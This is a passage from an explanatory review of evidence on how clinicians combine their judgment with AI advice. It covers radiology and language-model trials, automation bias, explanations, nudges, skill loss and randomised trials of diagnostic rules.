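The AI then analyses the same film, and its output also has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the radiologist treats this as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again, which gives 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI responded to exactly the shadow she saw, its output adds no new information and the probability is still 31%. If the two readings overlap only in part, the correct probability is somewhere in between.

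She can make this mistake and still give the AI too little weight. The researchers described each radiologist's final estimate with a formula, written here in terms of odds:

final odds = (AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would use the likelihood ratio of the AI's output after allowing for what the radiologist already knows. In the version that best fitted the data, the radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The table applies these weights to the example.

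| How the radiologist uses the AI's output | Her final estimate |
|---|---|
| Ignores it, or recognises that it repeats her own evidence | 31% |
| Treats it as new evidence and gives it full weight | 64% |
| Treats it as new evidence but uses the weights estimated in the study | 41% |

An estimate of 41% is too high if the two readings overlap completely and too low if they are independent. The two errors are opposite in this example, but they don't necessarily cancel out in each patient.

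Automation neglect cannot explain the harm by itself. A radiologist who only gave the AI too little weight would adjust her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so any resulting change in her decision would be an improvement. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and her own can make her adjust in the wrong direction.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 60% chance of an opacity, and the AI's estimate is 30%. An accurate model has given the same film a lower probability than she did, which is normally a reason to lower her estimate. With the weights from the study, she would instead raise it to about 67%. If only 10% of such patients have an opacity, the AI's 30% is evidence for one when taken by itself, but she has already counted the shadow that raised it above 10%.

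The radiologists did something similar. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities on average after seeing it, whereas a perfect reasoner would have given lower ones. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent implied a change in the wrong direction, and the radiologists' estimates moved about four percentage points further from the reference diagnosis. In another 25%, it implied a change in the right direction without overshooting, and their estimates moved nearly ten points closer. In the other half of readings, their estimates moved about three points further away, so the average improvement was near zero.

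The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was close to zero. This rules out the simpler explanation that they let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them, for fear of being sued over a missed diagnosis. The two-error account is still an interpretation. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and it depends on the assumption that the radiologists' sliders captured everything that both they and the AI had taken from the film. The finding that assistance helped in some cases and harmed in others comes directly from the experiment and doesn't depend on the formula.

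### Doctor alone or AI alone

If doctors combine the evidence badly, it may be better not to ask them to combine it. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction to work out whether each case should be decided by the AI, a radiologist who cannot see the prediction, or a radiologist who can. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing.

Whether the AI, the radiologist or both should read a case depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs. For airspace opacity, if a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should read nearly every case alone, because a second opinion isn't worth the radiologist's time. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's prediction. Even when the AI's predictions improved the radiologists' readings, the AI alone was more accurate. When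 the AI was unsure, radiologists did better by themselves.

Delegating cases this way would lead to fewer serious errors than having radiologists read every film, with or without the AI, and would save about half of their time. But the advice to keep the two apart holds only while radiologists make these mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would be to show them the prediction in many more cases. The study did not test whether longer training or feedback on their results could help them combine it better.

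The calculation also leaves out complications that a hospital would face immediately. It considers one finding at a time, but a single film can show an obvious heart abnormality and an uncertain lung finding. Radiologists might also read films differently if they knew that the AI had already taken the easy cases.

### Evidence from other tasks

One experiment with one old model could be a special case. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and people doing small online jobs.

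In the study, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, wrote in an article on the study that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

Comparison with the better of the two is a hard test, and chance makes it a little harder because whichever scored higher in a small experiment was probably somewhat lucky. This cannot fully explain the results, though, because they depended strongly on which was better to begin with.

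| Better alone | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| People | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| AI | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

One of the pooled studies shows the pattern well because it tested different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong about it. This explanation fits the figures, but they did not test it.

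The radiologists did worse than this average would suggest. The AI was better than most of them, so they were unlikely to improve on its results, but people in that position usually improve on their own unaided results, and these radiologists did not. Results varied greatly across the 106 experiments. Neither expertise nor two popular remedies, explaining the AI's answer and displaying how confident it was, accounted for the variation.

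Results in health care are similar. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinician and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for human-AI teams. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured task performance rather than patient outcomes.

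The type of task mattered too. Losses were concentrated in decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of answers. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although with only 34 results this could be chance. Much of a doctor's work with a language model falls between the two, since she may use it to draft a list of possible diagnoses and then must choose one.

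### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial of this kind. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as well as their usual reference sources. Other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

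Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the confidence interval for the doctors' gain, from −4 to 8 percentage points, excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The score for GPT-4 alone is less certain than it looks, because it comes from three runs of the same six cases.

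Doctors with access to a system that scored 92% may have done no better because they stuck to their first idea, dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, or asked the system for the wrong things. Goh and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. The researchers had refined their own prompt in advance and pasted in each whole case, while the doctors typed whatever they liked. The doctors were therefore not really seeing the answers that scored 92%, which makes this trial a weaker test of how people respond to good advice than the radiology experiment.

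A second trial gave a different result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024; journal version 2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 92 doctors what they would do next in five difficult cases, such as a lump found by accident in the lung of a patient who might not come back for a follow-up scan. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43% on average and doctors without it 36%. GPT-4 alone scored 44%, so doctors who used the model did about as well as the model did by itself.

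They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may have made them think harder. Or they may just have written more. Language models write long answers, and these had an advantage because the scorers gave points for every reasonable suggestion and took none away for bad ones.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* compares the two trials and suggests that their results may differ because of the tasks, the information provided, the scoring or the way doctors used the model. Both trials are now mostly of historical interest as tests of a model. They used GPT-4 before late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

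### Comparisons from 2026

More recent studies comparing doctors alone, a model alone, and doctors with a model are small, and their tasks differ from ordinary diagnosis. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* used five cases. The model alone and doctors with the model scored about the same, and both scored higher than doctors alone. Goh's second trial had a similar result, but five cases from a field with its own system of diagnosis are weak evidence for a general rule.

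In an intensive care study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. They preferred AI drafts revised by a doctor to explanations written by a doctor or AI alone. This fits the common expectation that the two do better together, and Vaccaro and colleagues' review suggests that such a gain is more likely in writing tasks like this one. A doctor revising a draft can correct a wrong sentence and leave the rest, without having to decide how much a single number should change her mind.

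| Study and measure | Doctor alone | Doctor with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis: median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management: mean score | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*: mean points | 29.0 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*: share rated 4 or higher | 65% | 85% | 53% |

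The way a model presents its advice may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment from April 2026, found that doctors with advice from a language model were more accurate overall than doctors without it, but the gain depended on the format. The model's standard answer raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, and either difference could be due to chance. This seems to conflict with the finding that explanations made no difference across the 106 earlier experiments, though those experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI.

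Another approach is to combine doctors' and models' answers with a formula. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, a 2025 study, collected diagnoses from doctors and from five language models separately and merged them statistically. The mixed groups were more accurate than doctors alone or models alone, so doctors knew things that the models missed, at least on written cases. As in the radiology experiment, a simple calculation recovered more of the useful information than people did when they had to weigh someone else's answer against their own.

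### Do doctors now hold back the best systems?

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors drew on such findings to argue in the medical journal *JAMA* that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work is likely to make the results worse. The argument comes in the opening of their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which appears on the website of the investment firm Khosla Ventures. Doctors' organisations, by contrast, want AI to stay in a supporting role, and the physician Robert Wachter has predicted that care by AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

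*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) summarises their evidence that AI is reaching that point. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 16% of a subset of those cases. Google's AMIE system took better histories than doctors in 159 simulated consultations. In 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did.

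These are large differences, but the conditions favoured the AI. The doctors in the Microsoft comparison had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which they would normally use for a difficult case. More importantly, by the time a case is written up, a doctor has already talked to the patient, decided which complaints matter, examined the right places and left out irrelevant details. Goh and colleagues gave this as a reason not to read their 92% as support for letting a model diagnose patients unsupervised.

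Written cases also remove the doctor's best chance of improving on the model's prediction. If she and the model have the same page of text, she has no extra information about the patient, and the comparison only measures who uses the text better. Recht's proof, described earlier, shows how strongly those conditions favour a formula. In the radiology experiment, the clinical history improved readings, and the AI had no access to it. A language model could read that history, so this advantage may not last, though the model would still lack anything nobody had written down.

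The simulated consultations partly address this objection, because AMIE had to ask for the information itself. But a simulated patient has a condition chosen in advance, and does not have several problems at once or a reason to hide one. The essay's strongest example from real care is a trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, adjusting a dose towards a measured target is a narrow task with rapid feedback, and the trial compared the AI with standard care, not with a doctor supervising the same AI.

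Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that most of the cited studies measured steps in care, such as choosing tests or following guidelines. Decades of research on hospital quality have shown that improving these steps does not always make patients healthier. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that trials comparing doctors with AI show rapid progress in clinical reasoning but do not establish that the systems are safe or effective in real care.

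The American Medical Association's reply was less relevant. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Perhaps they wouldn't, but patients' preferences don't show whether doctors or models are more accurate. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who wrote the essay, have their own interests in the debate. Neal runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

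The essay is right that a doctor can lower the performance of a better system. This happened when people judged hotel reviews, and in the radiology experiment when the AI's probability was close to zero. But the essay also treats a system that is better overall as better in every case. CheXpert was better than most radiologists overall, yet they did better without it in the cases where it was unsure. A newer model would presumably be unsure less often, but researchers would still have to measure how many such cases remain for each tool and whether doctors could recognise them.

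Studies in which researchers plant errors in the advice test only whether doctors notice when a tool is wrong. A full answer would need a trial that assigned real patients to a doctor, an AI or both, made the AI collect its own facts, and followed the patients long enough to see how they fared. The essay acknowledges that rules on liability, regulation and payment limit how far anyone can test AI alone on real patients.

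## How often do clinicians follow advice that is wrong?

When a tool gives wrong advice, some clinicians abandon their own correct answer and follow the advice. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) lists four early studies in which this happened in 6% to 11% of all cases where clinicians consulted a computer. Experiments in which researchers planted errors have found much larger effects. A hospital cannot judge a tool from either figure alone, because a tool that leads clinicians to change some correct decisions may also help them correct many more wrong ones.

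A doctor can follow wrong advice without trusting the tool too much. Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases, a doctor is right in 70%, and she can't tell which cases the tool gets wrong. Her best policy is to accept every answer, including the wrong ones. To demonstrate automation bias, or too much reliance on a tool, a study has to show that clinicians would have done better by relying on it less.

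### Errors of commission and omission

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research. Goddard writes that Skitka and colleagues introduced it in 1999 after an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft. Students with an unreliable computer aid made more errors on some tasks than students with no aid, and many followed the aid even after hearing that it could be wrong.

Skitka's team distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, for example when software mislabels a normal heartbeat as atrial fibrillation and the doctor prescribes a blood thinner. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the tool raised no alarm, for example when software does not mark a tumour on a scan and the radiologist misses it.

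Clinicians follow wrong advice in ordinary care as well as in laboratory studies. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study that measured errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so the drop may not be the same size in a screening clinic.

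Which kind of error is more common varies between studies. Goddard cites one aviation study in which people made errors of omission in 55% of cases and no errors of commission, and two others in which errors of commission were more frequent. Omissions are probably harder to guard against, because a doctor can check a false alarm, such as a wrongly marked spot on a scan, but has no reason to look again when an alarm is missing. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

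### Mistakes that would have happened anyway

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, observe that most studies find better overall performance with decision support but often leave out the new errors the tools introduce. Estimating how many errors are new requires knowing how often clinicians would have made the same mistake without the advice.

Goddard's thesis pools four studies that compared clinicians' mistakes with and without a computer. In three of them, clinicians read ECGs with or without a computer's wrong interpretation. In the fourth, nurses checked drug orders that contained errors, either on a computer system or in handwriting. Clinicians made the mistake being studied 54% of the time with the computer and 42% of the time without it. The pooled estimate was a 26% relative increase in the risk of a wrong decision (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

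Most of the mistakes that matched the computer's would therefore have happened anyway, and attributing all of them to the tool would greatly exaggerate its effect. The mistakes it did cause could still be serious. In one of the ECG studies, 17 of 56 trainee doctors who saw a wrong interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to reopen the heart's arteries, compared with 5 of 49 who did not see it.

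Other studies ask clinicians for an answer before and after they see the advice. Goddard did this with 26 family doctors in England's health service, who each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients. The advice was wrong in 30% of the cases. The table compares her results with those of two earlier studies of the same kind. For Westbrook's study, the share of corrected answers is calculated from the other two figures.

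| Study | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues (1999) | 12% | 6% | 6 points |
| Westbrook and colleagues (2005) | 28% | 7% | 21 points |
| Goddard (2012) | 13.1% | 5.2% | 8 points |

All three systems did more good than harm, but the share of spoiled answers looks small partly because most of the advice was right. In Goddard's experiment, doctors changed 27 of 520 answers (5.2%) from right to wrong, but only 156 of the cases came with wrong advice. The doctors' first answers were right about half the time. If that was also true of those 156 cases, they started with about 78 correct answers and gave up about a third of them.

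### Workload, confidence and experience

Several studies in Goddard's review suggest that people rely more on a tool when they have more work or a more complex task. Following the advice saves effort, which leaves more attention for everything else. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it has usually been right, when they are doing several things at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

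The evidence on workload is mixed. In one study, people performed better on harder trials, perhaps because they inspected the raw data more closely. Goddard planned to test some of her family doctors under time pressure but dropped that part of the experiment because too few took part. Much of the other evidence comes from flight simulators and similar tasks, so it is uncertain how much more often clinicians follow wrong advice in an overloaded emergency department.

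Doctors who are unsure of their own diagnosis are more likely to accept a tool's diagnosis. In Goddard's experiment, doctors' confidence in their answer, their trust in the tool and the difficulty of the case all influenced how often they switched. Low confidence also makes people more likely to accept correct advice. The radiologists helped by the AI in Agarwal's experiment included those who were unsure without it. Low confidence becomes dangerous if doctors are unsure about the same cases that the tool gets wrong.

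In Goddard's experiment, doctors with fewer years of practice changed their answers more often, but they did not change significantly more correct answers to wrong ones. Other studies have found larger differences. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, though no such system existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

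| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly, right suggestion | Scans rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a scan was.

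These falls overstate the harm, however, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and the experiment did not include readings without any suggestion. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the scans correctly without a suggestion, right suggestions raised her accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40, which together make up the 60-point gap in the table. The readings also had no consequences for patients, so the radiologists had less reason to be careful than they would at work.

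In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with the AI's marks and once without. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

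Each group had only 30 such readings, so the result could easily understate slightly how often experienced readers accept false alarms. But they may have resisted them better than Dratsch's experienced readers did because the advice was easier to check. A mark on an artery shows the reader exactly where to look, and an expert can check in seconds whether the bulge is real. A suggested BI-RADS category is a conclusion about the whole scan, so checking it takes about as much work as rating the scan from the beginning. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes ease of checking as a general explanation of when AI helps clinicians, but accepts that no study has tested it.

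### Do explanations help clinicians notice errors?

If clinicians miss errors because the advice is hard to check, showing how the tool reached its answer should help. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They reviewed written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, each including a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

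Each participant judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw explanations, in the form of images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Accuracy without AI was 73%.

| Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Without explanations | With explanations |
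|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They should have revealed the bias because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed the model attending to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians either did not notice this or did not conclude that they should disregard the prediction.

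Explanations have not improved accuracy much elsewhere either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a highlighted image, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Goddard's review includes one study where people relied on a tool more appropriately after learning how it reasoned. Users who know how a tool reasons can anticipate when it will be wrong, whereas users given a highlighted image have to work that out for each case.

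### Doctors with training in AI

Training clinicians to question AI is another obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They tested whether doctors with such training would still accept a language model's errors. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

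The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They could also use their ordinary reference sources. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 doctors and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other 22.

*Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's public registration in the AEA RCT Registry, explains the scoring. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. They earned points for each part. The three doctors who marked the answers did not know which group each answer came from.

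| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted difference is a little larger than the simple gap between the scores because it comes from a statistical model. It is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If those errors did not lower scores in the other three, the average loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger still among doctors who read the wrong recommendations, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

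The trial therefore shows convincingly that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial cannot show whether it did because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

Both groups in the trial had ChatGPT, so the 14 points are the difference between flawed advice and error-free advice. As in the mammography experiment, this difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given. The trial therefore doesn't show that the doctors would have been better off without ChatGPT. A doctor who would have scored 73% by herself, for example, was neither helped nor harmed by the flawed recommendations.

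The doctors also had no reason to expect errors in half of the cases. A doctor who had found ChatGPT right nine times out of ten might give its advice sensible weight and still do badly in this experiment. For ordinary practice, the harm per error is more informative than the average over the six cases, because a tool that is wrong half the time would be a poor choice for any hospital.

One could also object that the trial shows the effect of false information in general, not of AI in particular. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, or hears one from a senior colleague, may also stop considering the right one.

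*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment that supports this. Researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. To establish automation bias in the strict sense, Qazi's trial would have needed a third group that received the same errors from a human source, as well as a group that received no advice.

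A patient who is misdiagnosed because a doctor followed a machine's wrong advice is no better off if a colleague's letter would have misled the doctor too. But the remedy depends on whether doctors are too easily swayed by any confident advice. If they are, warning them about machines in particular will not solve the problem, because they need a way to tell which advice to doubt, whatever its source.

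### A warning light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce doctors' deference to wrong AI advice in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model, and again planted serious errors in three. All the doctors had trained in using AI, for at least ten hours according to Decentrialz's copy of the trial's registration.

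Half of the doctors also received a two-part nudge, meaning a prompt that steers people without restricting what they can do. The first part stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, so that the doctors would know roughly how much to trust it. The second rated the recommendation for each case with a number and a traffic-light colour, based on the average of the scores given by three language models from different families.

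Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging but imprecise, since the true gain could be barely noticeable or almost twice the estimate. It also fits an earlier experiment in Goddard's review, in which people relied on a tool more appropriately when it showed a confidence level for each piece of advice instead of one fixed figure for the whole system.

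The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so the stated accuracy figure may have had no effect. Besides reminding doctors to be careful, the traffic light gave them the combined assessment of three other models, which is new evidence about the case. A doctor who rejected a recommendation because of a red light was following one piece of automated advice over another.

The light's usefulness in a hospital depends on whether other models can detect ChatGPT's own mistakes. In the trial, people had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, so an independent model had a good chance of detecting them. But language models learn from much of the same medical text and may make the same mistakes. When they all do, the light will be green, and the doctor will have more reason to accept the error than without the light.

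### From harm per error to net effect

The experiments with planted errors measure how much damage a wrong answer does. To find out whether a tool helps on balance, one also needs to know how much a right answer helps and how often the tool errs. Let G be the gain in accuracy from right advice, L the loss from wrong advice and e the share of cases in which the advice is wrong. The average effect is

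(1 − e) × G − e × L

which is positive when

e < G / (G + L).

If right advice raises a doctor's score by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 20, the tool helps on balance as long as its advice is wrong in fewer than a third of cases, because 10 / (10 + 20) is one third.

| Share of cases with wrong advice | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| 10% | +7 points |
| 20% | +4 points |
| 33% | 0 |
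| 50% | −5 points |

The same tool could therefore look harmful in an experiment where it is wrong in half the cases and be useful in a clinic where it is wrong in one case out of ten.

Jabbour's trial included cases without AI, so it estimates both quantities. The standard model added 2.9 points and the biased one subtracted 11.3. If a hospital's model behaved like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, it would do more harm than good once the second group exceeded 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20% of patients. With explanations, the limit would be about 33%. Both figures are rough because the confidence intervals are wide.

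The family doctors in Goddard's study could have used a less accurate tool and still benefited. The tool's advice was right in 70% of cases. If the doctors corrected wrong answers only after right advice, and abandoned right answers only after wrong advice, then right advice improved accuracy by 13.1 / 0.7, or about 19 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 5.2 / 0.3, or about 17. At those rates, the advice could be wrong in roughly 52% of cases before it reduced overall accuracy. These doctors had a lot to gain because they got only half of the cases right unaided.

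Qazi's first trial gives only the sum of G and L, which was about 28 points. If right advice from ChatGPT added 10 points to doctors' unaided scores, the limit would be 10 / 28, or 36%. If it added only two points, as GPT-4 did in Goh's first trial, the limit would be 7%. A third group of doctors without ChatGPT would have shown which figure is closer.

The calculation treats L as fixed, but the loss from each error may grow as errors become rarer. Goddard's review found that people monitor a tool less closely when it is highly but not perfectly reliable. Suppose a developer reduces the error rate in the example from 20% to 5%, and doctors come to trust the tool so much that the loss from each error doubles from 20 points to 40. The average effect still rises from 4 points to 7.5 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40), so the better tool is worth having, but each wrong answer puts the patient in more danger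 than before.

Accuracy scores are also a poor measure of what happens to patients. A tool that prevents ten unnecessary X-rays but causes one missed cancer raises the average number of correct decisions, yet it may still do more harm than good. To account for this, a hospital would have to weight each kind of error by its consequences, as it does when it sets a decision threshold.

### Loss of skill

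The net effect can also change over time if clinicians lose the ability to work without the tool. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who had become used to these marks found fewer growths when the software was off.

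*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

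This was an observational study, and nobody assigned patients or doctors at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* criticises it for this because seasonal variation, an existing trend or a change in the kinds of patients could explain the result. The change in patients is a particular concern because, once the centres had AI, someone decided which patients would be examined without it. If those patients were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

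Even if using the AI did cause the doctors to find fewer growths, they may not have lost any skill. They could have paid less attention when the software was off, or hurried through procedures that now seemed old-fashioned. Such habits might be easy to reverse. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The study also did not follow them long enough to show whether detection recovered. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test all of them without it.

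The software could still be worth using even if doctors became worse at detecting adenomas without it. In two randomised trials that the review describes, similar software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If the software raises that share by 9 points when it is on, and the share falls by 6 points when it is off, a clinic that uses it in more than 40% of colonoscopies finds adenomas in more patients overall. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different countries and patients, but it shows that the patients most at risk are those at clinics that use the software only occasionally.

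As doctors lose skill, their freedom to override an advisory tool protects fewer patients, because a doctor can catch a growth the software misses only if she would have seen it herself. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that hospitals test how well clinicians perform without AI and track how often they disagree with it. Nobody has yet shown that such checks would reveal a decline early enough to correct it.

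## What has happened when such tools were used in real care?

The experiments in the last two sections mostly measured how clinicians answer test cases. In a working clinic, a doctor may never open the tool, and many patients recover whatever she decides. Studies in real care have mostly found that advisory tools change some decisions without measurably changing patients' health. Doctors have often disregarded the advice, especially advice to do less. Rules that doctors had to follow have sometimes produced clearer benefits, but those rules covered narrower decisions.

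### Randomised trials of diagnostic rules

The 2017 review by Sanders and colleagues covers 27 randomised trials, across 14 conditions, that compared care with and without a diagnostic rule. Doctors had to follow the rule's recommendation in seven of the trials and could override it in nearly all the others.

The best evidence for advisory use comes from treating sore throats. In five trials, doctors who had a rule prescribed antibiotics 14% less often than doctors without one (95% confidence interval 1% to 25%). In one of these trials, in British general practice, half of the patients whose doctors used a score called FeverPAIN had recovered within four days, compared with five days for patients whose doctors used delayed prescriptions.

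Advice had less effect elsewhere. In two Canadian trials, emergency doctors were expected to apply a rule but could override it. The rule for neck injuries reduced scans and X-rays, and no injuries were missed, but the one for head injuries did not reduce head scans. In three trials with feverish children, rules did not improve care. In five trials of suspected appendicitis, surgeons with a score performed about a third fewer unnecessary operations, but the confidence interval ran from 57% fewer to 8% more.

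Only three of the 27 trials had patients' health as their main outcome. Most measured what doctors did, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug. The doctors usually knew which group they were in, so those given a rule may have followed it more closely than they otherwise would. The reviewers judged 20 of the trials to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least three of six respects.

### Low scores in chest pain

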